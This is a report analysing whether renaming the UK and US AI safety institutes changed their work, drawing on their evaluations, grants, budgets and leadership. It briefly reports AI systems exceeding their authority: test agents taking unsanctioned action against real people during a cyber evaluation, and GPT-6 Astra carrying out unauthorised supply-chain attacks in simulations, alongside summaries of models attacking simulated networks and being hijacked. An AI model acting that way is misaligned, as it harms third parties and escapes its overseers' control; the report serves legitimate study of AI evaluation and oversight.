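Bias is the only risk that Kyle clearly removed from the mandate, so a real change in the work should be easiest to see there. But none of the 23 posts from the year before the renaming mentions bias or discrimination in its title or summary. An early description of the testing programme on AISI's website lists cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities and safeguards, along with "foundational safety and societal resilience research". A broader study could have included a test of bias, but the institute evidently did not advertise it.

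The "systemic AI safety" grants, which Meyer cited when he argued that the institute was abandoning social harms, are the best evidence against his argument. AISI opened the scheme in October 2024, offering up to £200,000 per project. It announced 20 awards in April 2025, seven weeks after the renaming, so it did not cancel the scheme when it changed its name.

None of the 72 posts since the renaming mentions bias in its title or summary either. The institute seems to have published almost nothing on the subject before the renaming and nothing since, which supports Kyle's statement that its work "doesn't centre on" bias. Excluding bias may have limited future projects more than it ended existing ones.

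The institute continued to work on topics close to freedom of speech, the other subject Kyle had excluded. In September 2025 it published a large study of how people use chatbots to find political information and whether the chatbots mislead them. An official trying to avoid everything Vance had complained about in Paris would probably not have chosen that topic.

### A security study: Claude Mythos Preview

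Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. According to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

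AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each task tests one skill, whereas a real intruder has to combine many.

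The institute therefore also built "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from finding a way around a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and performance was still improving at that limit.

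Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned against concluding that it is bad at attacking such equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to pass through first. A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three.

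With only ten attempts, the improvement from three successes to six could partly be luck. By a standard statistical calculation, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 11% and 60%. The average number of steps is more informative because it also counts partial progress.

The ranges also had no defenders or defensive software, and the tests did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected networks once it had access to them, but that its performance against good defences was still unknown. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses a different objection from sceptics, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's own results also show a smaller gap than the attention given to Mythos might suggest, since GPT-5.5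 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. This objection challenges the view that Mythos is exceptional, but it makes the tests more important, because more than one company had a model with these capabilities.

This study closely fits the new name, but AISI began building such tests in 2023, under its first name. The ranges are a harder version of those tests.

### A persuasion study with no attacker

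In June 2026, researchers at AISI, Oxford and two other universities released the preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, on whether AI can out-argue skilled persuaders.

In the main experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best persuaders in every group except the ordinary workers could win up to £1,000.

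| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their improvement over their first attempt was too small to distinguish from chance.

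The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human speed and length. Without those limits, it replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The restricted AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experimental conditions, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. But the restricted AI differed in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot prove that making fewer claims was the cause.

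For the last experiment, the researchers recruited fundraisers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Talking with a fundraiser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to take part in paid research, and people who had not would have less reason to spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot.

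The researchers mention security concerns, including scams, covert influence campaigns and AI systems that might manipulate the people checking them, but the experiments involve no attacker. They concern ordinary political argument and charitable giving, and a campaign that used such a system openly might be doing nothing wrong. The study would have needed no explanation under the institute's old name. The institute was already interested in how people relate to chatbots before the renaming, and in September 2024 it published a study of whether people want AI to be more human-like.

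### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, five months after the renaming, to fund outside research on making AI systems follow human intentions and remain under human control. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project began with over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent more than 800 applications. AISI shortlisted 101 and chose 60.

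Few of the 60 projects would fit in a conventional security programme. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes explanations and another checks them, to make the reasoning easier for people to inspect. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying what rules and incentives would keep advanced AI under control, and whether designers could shape a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

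These projects are strong evidence that the institute did not give up its original concerns when it changed its name. A minister who wanted it to work only on threats from criminals and hostile states would be very unlikely to have let it start a fund for research on loss of control. The grants are also harder to dismiss than a sentence in a speech, because each one commits between £50,000 and £1 million.

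But some of the money comes from companies and from abroad. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other supporters include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Canada's institute, so the total overstates what the British government itself was willing to spend on alignment. Companies are also helping to pay for research into problems with their own products, although AISI says outside experts and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

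In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round of the programme in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and AISI expected it to open that summer. But AISI's website for the programme, *The Alignment Project*, now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely and mentions other academic grants instead. This might be due to a change of priorities, or to a lack of money, because the first round used up the whole £27 million.

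### American tests, from Claude and o1 to Chinese models

In late 2024, when both still had "safety" in their names, the American and British institutes published two joint evaluations, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. They had tested each model before its release. The American body also published draft guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of their own models.

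The centre's best-known publications under its second name were about Chinese models. The first came out on 30 September 2025. CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that the centre compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, using 19 benchmarks. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, the American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. The DeepSeek models were also easier to hijack and repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.

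Some of these results concern security in the usual sense. If an attacker can hijack an AI agent that reads a company's email, the company has a security problem, whoever built the agent. Other results concern competition. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists performance, cost, security and adoption together as areas in which DeepSeek lagged, though a higher running cost does not endanger a model's users. The centre also found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, which would matter to officials worried about market share as well as those worried about backdoors.

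The political purpose was fairly open. *Tech war* (South China Morning Post, 2025) notes that the report called the Chinese models "adversary AI" and followed the White House's request for such evaluations in the AI Action Plan. Howard Lutnick called reliance on DeepSeek "dangerous and shortsighted" (quoted in Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). This gives readers reason to ask which comparisons the centre chose and whether it would have published a result that favoured DeepSeek, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

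The centre's later work partly answers that question. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 in July. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight (freely downloadable) model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released the month before. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, an American model about six months older, but in cyber tasks it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older.

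These comparisons use a scale that combines many benchmarks. NIST explains that a gap of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. The centre also reported that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

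An office that only wanted to disparage Chinese technology would not have published these findings. The UK institute reached a similar conclusion about cyber ability that July, when it put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models. For most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

A few days after the GLM-5.2 assessment came out, the two institutes published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models in cyber ability. The same partners had run the joint tests of 2024, but by 2026 both had new names, the model was Chinese and the published result concerned cyber-attacks. The subject of the US centre's public work had changed, in line with the duties it gained in June 2025. "Security" would have described this change much better than the "standards and innovation" in the centre's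 actual name.

Its other publications fit that name better. NIST's news list for the centre includes a paper on the statistics of model evaluations and another on how to monitor AI systems after release. The centre also agreed to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate models and began an initiative to help AI agents work securely and be compatible with one another. Publications like these are close to NIST's traditional work, and neither paper depends on a particular view of AI risk.

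### Agreements with American companies and a halt in publication

Although the centre's published evaluations shifted towards Chinese models, it did not necessarily stop testing American ones. By the time it signed its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, some of them unreleased, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release.

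Most of those evaluations are not public, and access may be one reason. An open-weight model is available to everyone, so the centre can test it without asking the developer. It sees an unreleased American model only if the company agrees, and a company might stop sharing its models if the government published an embarrassing result. The public record would then mostly cover Chinese models even if the staff spent most of their time on American ones. In 2024, however, Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in joint tests and the institutes published the results, so publication was possible.

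The centre then largely stopped publishing. In August 2026 Congress began asking why the centre no longer released reports on how safely AI systems were performing, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and by November it still had not resumed. On 24 November the newest item under "News and Updates" on the centre's NIST page was still the GLM-5.2 assessment from July. The centre published its draft guidance on measuring uplift that day, but nothing new on particular models.

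The gap lasted for months, during which several companies disclosed that their models had been involved in cyber-attacks. Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might be muting findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, said such consequential decisions should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye". The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the reason for the halt remains unknown. Staff departures, classified work or political caution could explain it.

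The third name cannot have caused the missing reports, because Congress was already asking about them before Trump signed the order on "super intelligence". Meanwhile, the UK institute was publishing even when the findings reflected badly on it. That summer, its test agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI disclosed the incident and in October published an analysis of why Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, had behaved that way.

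### The Network's joint tests and guidance

The Network's members held a joint testing exercise in 2025, when it was still called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's July post about the exercise discusses AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The exercise's stated aim was to improve the methods for testing agents, so measurement was already the main purpose five months before the Network added the word to its name.

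Since the renaming, the Network's main publications have been about how to evaluate AI in general. In February 2026 it released a list of key practices and open questions, and in July it completed its first guidance document. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which summarises the contents, evaluators should decide what they want to find out and choose suitable benchmarks. They should keep settings and scoring rules consistent so that others can compare the results, and try several ways of getting a model to show its full ability. They should also keep proper logs and check them for errors.

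The document is for independent evaluators, who might test a model for hacking skills or check whether it is good enough for a customer service desk. AISI says such evaluators help promote "trusted adoption" of AI. That phrase would suit a government that dislikes talk of risk, but the advice would be just as useful to one that worries about risk, since a badly run test for biological weapons can miss a real danger when evaluators don't try hard enough to get the answer out of the model.

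Some members also published their own papers on the open questions. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be open about how they run their tests, except about sensitive material such as test questions on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, including how to identify the relevant risks. France's argued that evaluators with limited resources should first ask which decision a test will inform. The first two papers openly discuss dangers, which the new name does not mention.

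The Network's subject changed less than its description, but the form of its publications changed. The 2025 exercise tested agents for particular problems, such as fraud. The 2026 guidance applies to any problem, and each government can decide whether to use it on the dangerous ones. The members planned to work on agents again next.

### Better hacking tools and unpublished tests

AI models improved quickly at cyber tasks in these years. The UK's AISI estimates how long a cyber task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it calculated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At that rate, the length would have grown about eightfold in the 14 months between the renaming and the Mythos tests. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded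 the trend.

These estimates are uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and for many tasks the institute relied on experts' guesses about how long a person would need. But the trend is clear, and it is a better explanation than the new name for why the cyber posts came late. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks, so there was much less to report.

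Better models may also explain some of the growth in work on loss of control. An agent that can attack a network when instructed may also do so uninstructed. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the target relies on) that nobody had authorised. Those posts are therefore not all proof that staff were resisting the new name.

Unpublished work is a more serious problem for the comparison. AISI said in its research agenda that it could not disclose all its methods and aims, and it gave no details of its work on dual-use science. Its blog had no post mainly about chemical or biological misuse until October 2026. But New York Times reporters who visited that spring watched staff trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax, according to The Indian Express.

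Unpublished work probably differs from published work, because institutes have more reason to withhold a test about weapons than a study of charitable giving. Publications therefore make the institutes' work look less concerned with security than it is. If the British renaming did push staff towards secret projects with the intelligence services, their work could have changed a great deal with little sign of it on the institute's blog. The same is true of the US centre, whose May 2026 agreements allow tests in classified settings.

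## Budgets, staff and lines of command

An institute's budget covers its secret work as well as its published work, so it can show changes that a blog can't. It is also better evidence of the institute's priorities than a name, because money or staff given to one team can't go to another. But governments tend to publish only a total for each institute, not how it is divided.

### What Britain spends on its institute

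Until July 2026 the UK institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Kyle ran when he chose the new name. On 4 April 2025, seven weeks after the renaming, DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for the 2025–26 financial year. It described this as "continued investment" in a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, a purpose that also fits the old name.

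The government's Spending Review that June set aside £240 million more, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October DSIT (2025) divided this into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 and said in a footnote that the money was "to maintain current operations". The annual budget therefore falls by 9% and then stays flat for four years while prices rise. DSIT expected its overall research budget to grow faster than inflation over the same period.

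The government would probably have funded a much larger security programme if it had wanted one, so the footnote fits better with Kyle's assurance that the work wouldn't change. However, neither of DSIT's tables includes the year before the renaming, so they don't show whether the total jumped when the name changed. DSIT also warned that it might move money between years and programmes.

The New York Times report in The Indian Express puts the government's backing for the institute at £360 million, but the official figures add up to £306 million for the five years to March 2030. The newspaper may have counted money from before April 2025, or someone may have swapped the last two digits. Either way, the figure covers several years, so comparing it with the $10 million a year that the same article gives for the US centre is misleading. The Associated Press puts the US centre's annual budget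 at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which is right, since the institute's £60 million a year is about $80 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used.

The New York Times also counted roughly 100 employees. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) said the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff, so its total staff, including policy and administration, must be higher. The department's top official gave no earlier figure for comparison. He described the institute's field as "AI safety and security research", 17 months after Kyle had removed "safety" from its name.

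Salaries account for a fairly small part of the £66 million budget. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, so 100 people at that ceiling would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the total. The rest presumably goes on computing, other staff and outside research. A director could redirect much of it without moving any posts, and a headcount would not show the change.

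### Crime, defence and grants

The best British support for the tracking reading would be evidence that money or posts had moved to the criminal misuse team or to defence partners. The published budgets have a single line for the institute, with no breakdown by team. Hogarth's statement on the new team, in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, mentions a "deepening partnership with the national security community" but no money or posts. The team exists and has published research, but these sources don't show whether it has five people or thirty.

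The institute had ties to defence bodies before it was renamed. Sims, in Security Matters magazine, reported the launch of the Laboratory for AI Security Research with £8.22 million of government money. Its partners included the defence ministry's laboratory, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the institute, then still called the AI Safety Institute. This earlier partnership may be why Kyle's accounts differed on whether the institute's collaboration with the defence ministry's laboratory was new. The £8.22 million went to the security research laboratory, so it doesn't show how much of its own budget the institute was spending on defence.

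Grants are easier to sort by subject, and their focus appears to have shifted to security with the change of name. Under its first name, the institute earmarked £8.5 million for research on systemic safety, including £4 million for the first round, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. On 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the renaming, the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for areas critical to national security "such as AI misuse".

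The Alignment Project does not fit that pattern, because it funds research on loss of control. Its £27 million, not all of it from the British government, is more than five times the size of the Challenge Fund. Narayan (2026) cited the project alongside the institute's own research on models that might evade human control in *Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 answer to a parliamentary question about AI and national security.

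### The US centre's ten million dollars

For fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) treats the $10 million maximum as a simple allocation, as do most press reports. The failed House bill of 2024 would have given its own testing centre the same amount in the first year.

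NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives the centre a slightly higher base of $11 million and shows what the administration wanted next.

| Fiscal year | NIST's whole AI programme | Posts in the whole programme | US centre alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $51 million | 81 | No separate figure |
| 2026 | $56 million | 93 | $10–11 million |
| 2027 (requested) | $73 million | 127 | $27 million |

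The 93 posts belong to the whole programme, so the centre has fewer, though NIST intended all 34 additional posts for it. In fiscal 2025, the year of the first renaming, NIST committed $38 million of its $51 million for AI and had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff in its 81 posts. Slow hiring or departures could explain both shortfalls.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the request for the centre at $28 million. The extra million is probably an inflation adjustment, because the requested rise in NIST's AI budget is $17 million before that adjustment and $16 million after it.

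Of the American evidence, this request comes closest to showing that the administration was willing to support the centre at the expense of other work. The administration wanted to cut NIST's total from $1.85 billion to $854 million, and the centre's expansion was the only increase on the agency's list of programme changes. About two-thirds of the cut was to come from ending one-off projects that Congress had added, but the administration also proposed taking $53 million from basic measurement science and smaller amounts from quantum research, biotechnology and cybersecurity. The administration still preferred testing AI models to nearly everything else NIST did, even though it had removed "safety" from the centre's name.

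Under the proposal, NIST would spend $11 million on rapid tests of American and foreign models for performance, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The 34 posts include five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. Only one post has "standards" in its title and none has "innovation", so the planned jobs match the centre's duties much more closely than they match its name.

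A budget request is weaker evidence than a budget, because the administration loses little if Congress refuses it. The House's draft bill gave NIST's laboratories slightly less overall than the administration had requested, and Gates and Szakal give no House figure for the centre. In November the Associated Press still put the centre's budget at $10 million. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

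NIST's target was to publish four evaluation reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027 without the increase, or eight with it. The centre had published no assessment of a model since July 2026, so even four reports would be a recovery.

### Changes of director

The UK institute's founding director, Oliver Ilott, stayed for about seven months after the renaming. He then became DSIT's interim director general for AI, and Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him in September 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said the choice "appears to cement" the focus on national security. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described it as a step "away from safety".

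The second half of that judgement has not held up well. The institute awarded its 60 alignment grants and published its study of AI persuasion while Beaumont was in charge. He may have brought closer ties with the intelligence agencies, as Transformer expected, but much of their joint work would be secret.

In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete became director (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). De Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI and had led the creation of the original Safety Institute (Oxford Martin School, *Henry de Zoete*). The new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, was "Head of Safety" in the 2023 taskforce (official biography, UK government, *Nate Burnikell*). So under the "security" name, leadership passed from the founding director to an intelligence official, and then to two people from the founding period.

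The US centre has had much less stable leadership. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, resigned after Trump's inauguration in early 2025, months before Lutnick removed "safety" from the name. She had chaired the Network, and THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair* reports that members elected Ilott to fill the vacancy in July 2025. Her departure is a simpler explanation for Britain's leading role in the Network than an American wish to withdraw from it.

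In April 2026, the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press. Chris Fall, a former head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science, took over that month and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites an unnamed department official who said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. If so, his departure is weak evidence about policy. Arvind Raman has been acting director since then while also running NIST, which has about 2,700 posts. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

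None of these American changes coincided with a new name. Kelly left the centre before it got its second name, and it had been without a permanent director for more than two months when Trump signed the "Super Intelligence" order.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. The Information did not name the officials, who would answer to Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. It also reported that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

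This account rests entirely on unnamed sources. A White House official described the plan to move the officials, and a senior Commerce Department official described Lutnick's invitation. Neither organisation had commented when Reuters published its summary.

The Associated Press gave a somewhat different account on 8 November, citing two former government officials, also unnamed, who said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement is less drastic than moving three people, though both accounts may describe the same change at different stages. The two reports seem to rely on different sources, so White House control had probably increased, but the details are less certain.

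The new arrangement adds to critics' fears that the centre's findings will be toned down to suit the technology industry. Staff who report to the president's advisers have less distance from his daily concerns than a technical agency inside NIST. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to do such work. Trump had put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Toh, of the Brennan Center, sees this as part of an effort to treat model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, and he thinks consumer protection, privacy and civil rights will suffer.

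Others argue that a centre close to the president will have more influence and perhaps more money. This is plausible for a body with a budget of $10 million, since a warning about a dangerous model is useful only if somebody with authority reads it in time. But the administration had already requested $27 million for the centre before the reported plan to move officials, so the centre did not need to be in the White House to win the administration's support for a larger budget.

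Britain's experience partly tests the worry about independence. In July 2026 a reorganisation broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* places it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, beside a taskforce that promotes the use of AI. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had already been advising the prime minister since August 2025. Yet the institute kept publishing, and in October it released an analysis of how its own test agents had gone wrong. Being close to the head of government evidently doesn't have to silence a testing body, though only a few months have passed since the move, and the UK institute is much larger and more established than the American one.

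Parliament has had some trouble reaching the institute since the move. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken until that week to confirm a meeting request made in July. The institute then offered a date when members would be away. A reorganisation and a new director could easily explain the delay.

The dates and reported reasons suggest that the US centre's new name and its change of managers, both in the autumn of 2026, were separate decisions. If The Information is right, Kratsios and Cairncross became involved around April, more than five months before Trump's order. The White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which is a reason to change reporting lines under any name, though the official had an interest in blaming Commerce and the explanation may be incomplete.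 The order changed vocabulary across the executive branch and would have applied to the centre whoever was running it. Both changes probably reflect the president's growing interest in AI that year, but neither required the other. Britain's institute was renamed in 2025 while still part of its department, and it kept that name when it left the department in 2026.

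## Bodies that kept "safety" or chose other words from the start

If institutes' names reflect their work, those that still have "safety" in their names should do visibly different work from those that dropped it. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, India and Australia all have institutes with "safety" in their names. France and the European Union are also useful comparisons, because France chose other words from the start and the EU uses "safety" for a unit inside a regulator.

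| Body | Start | Where it sits | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | 14 February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government agency | Evaluation methods and guides; support for public bodies and companies |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | 22 May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Testing, safe design of models, content assurance, research for policy |
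| "AI Safety" unit of the EU AI Office | June 2024 | European Commission | Systemic risks of the most capable models |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 12 November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal department | Research on the risks of advanced AI; testing |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | 27 November 2024 | ETRI, a state research institute | Classifying and evaluating risks; support for Korean AI companies |
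| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Projects and tools from partner organisations |
| INESIA (France) | 31 January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and national security secretariat, with the enterprise directorate | Evaluation and security of AI, through four existing bodies |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced 25 November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Monitoring, testing, advice to regulators |

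There is no sign that any of these bodies changed its name in 2026, though the latest dated evidence for Japan and India is from March. That month the Japan AI Safety Institute published its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), and New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, called the Indian institute by its original name.

### What the "safety" institutes do

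Japan's AI Safety Institute has kept "safety" in its name while doing the kind of work the Network now calls "measurement, evaluation and science". According to the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), the Japanese government set it up to examine methods for evaluating AI safety. Two years later, the institute listed work on evaluation methods and guides first among its key actions.

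South Korea's AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) also has a duty to support industry, which sounds closer to the US centre's second name than to its own. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* gives the institute's purpose as evaluating and reducing risks and helping Korean companies become more competitive and expand abroad. Support for those companies is one of three headings in Korea AISI's *Vision & Mission*. The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, insisted that it was not a regulator. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reports that he started a consortium of 24 companies and institutions, partly so that safety rules would "not become obstacles".

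Lutnick also wanted the US centre to protect American companies from foreign rules. Kim seems to have meant that his institute would help companies meet those rules, whereas Lutnick told the centre to oppose them. Even so, both bodies test models and serve their country's industry, though only Kim's institute has "safety" in its name.

Singapore, unlike Canada, gave the title "AI Safety Institute" to a centre that already existed. The Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* dates the S$50 million grant that funds its work to October 2022, when no government had an AI safety institute. Singapore designated the centre as its AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024, the day after governments released the Seoul statement (Digital Trust Centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024)). This was also a kind of renaming, and it fits the signalling reading at least as well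 as Kyle's does. On that reading, Singapore chose "safety" because partners abroad wanted to hear it. But the centre also took on work that matched the title. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes it as leading the country's AI evaluation and testing, and the Digital Trust Centre adds safe model design, governance and "content assurance", which usually means ways to check whether text or images are genuine.

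Canada named its AI Safety Institute before settling what it would do. When the government launched it, The Logic reported that officials were still deciding which risks it would test for and whether it would examine models before release. The institute now lists impersonation and fraud among its concerns, along with systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". Kyle's letter about his "security" institute also included fraud and loss of control. CIFAR, the research organisation that runs part of the Canadian programme, said in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the institute's first priorities would come from the international scientific report led by Bengio. Kyle cited a newer edition of the same report three months later.

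(At the launch, an English statement from Canada's innovation minister called the body an institute "for Artificial Intelligence Security", probably because someone had translated *sécurité* too literally.)

India's institute is the hardest to compare, because outside organisations do much of the work. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub that universities and companies join by taking on projects, and IndiaAI (2025) invited proposals from them until June 2025. India is also outside the Network, so it had no part in that group's change of name.

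A reader who saw only these lists of tasks would probably guess that Japan's institute was the one with "measurement" in its name and Korea's the one with "innovation". This is weak evidence against the tracking reading. "Safety" is broad enough to cover all of this work, so none of the names is wrong, but they don't help anyone tell the institutes apart.

A more revealing test would be whether the unrenamed institutes' work moved towards security after February 2025, and by how much less than Britain's. But most of them are so new that there is little earlier work to compare. Japan founded its institute exactly a year before Kyle's announcement. Canada's and Korea's were about three months old that day, India had only just announced one, and Australia had none.

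An unchanged name also doesn't show that a government considered the question and chose to keep "safety". Renaming an institute means new signs, new web addresses and awkward questions from journalists, so a government that expects nothing in return will leave the name alone. Canada, Japan, Korea and Singapore stayed in the Network alongside the Americans through 2025 without renaming their institutes, so they had little reason to expect Washington to reward a new name. Their institutes' old names are therefore much weaker evidence that the work stayed the same than the worked example would suggest.

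### France's choice of words

The French government opened INESIA (Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle) on 31 January 2025, eleven days before Vance spoke in Paris and two weeks before Kyle spoke in Munich. Its name therefore included "évaluation" and "sécurité", which can mean "security", before "evaluation" or "security" became the fashionable replacement for "safety".

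*Sécurité* can mean either "safety" or "security", but who runs INESIA makes the intended meaning clearer. Indiplomacy (2025) reports that the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security leads it together with the economics ministry's enterprise directorate. LNE (2025), the French national metrology and testing laboratory, lists INESIA's aims as national security and public trust in AI.

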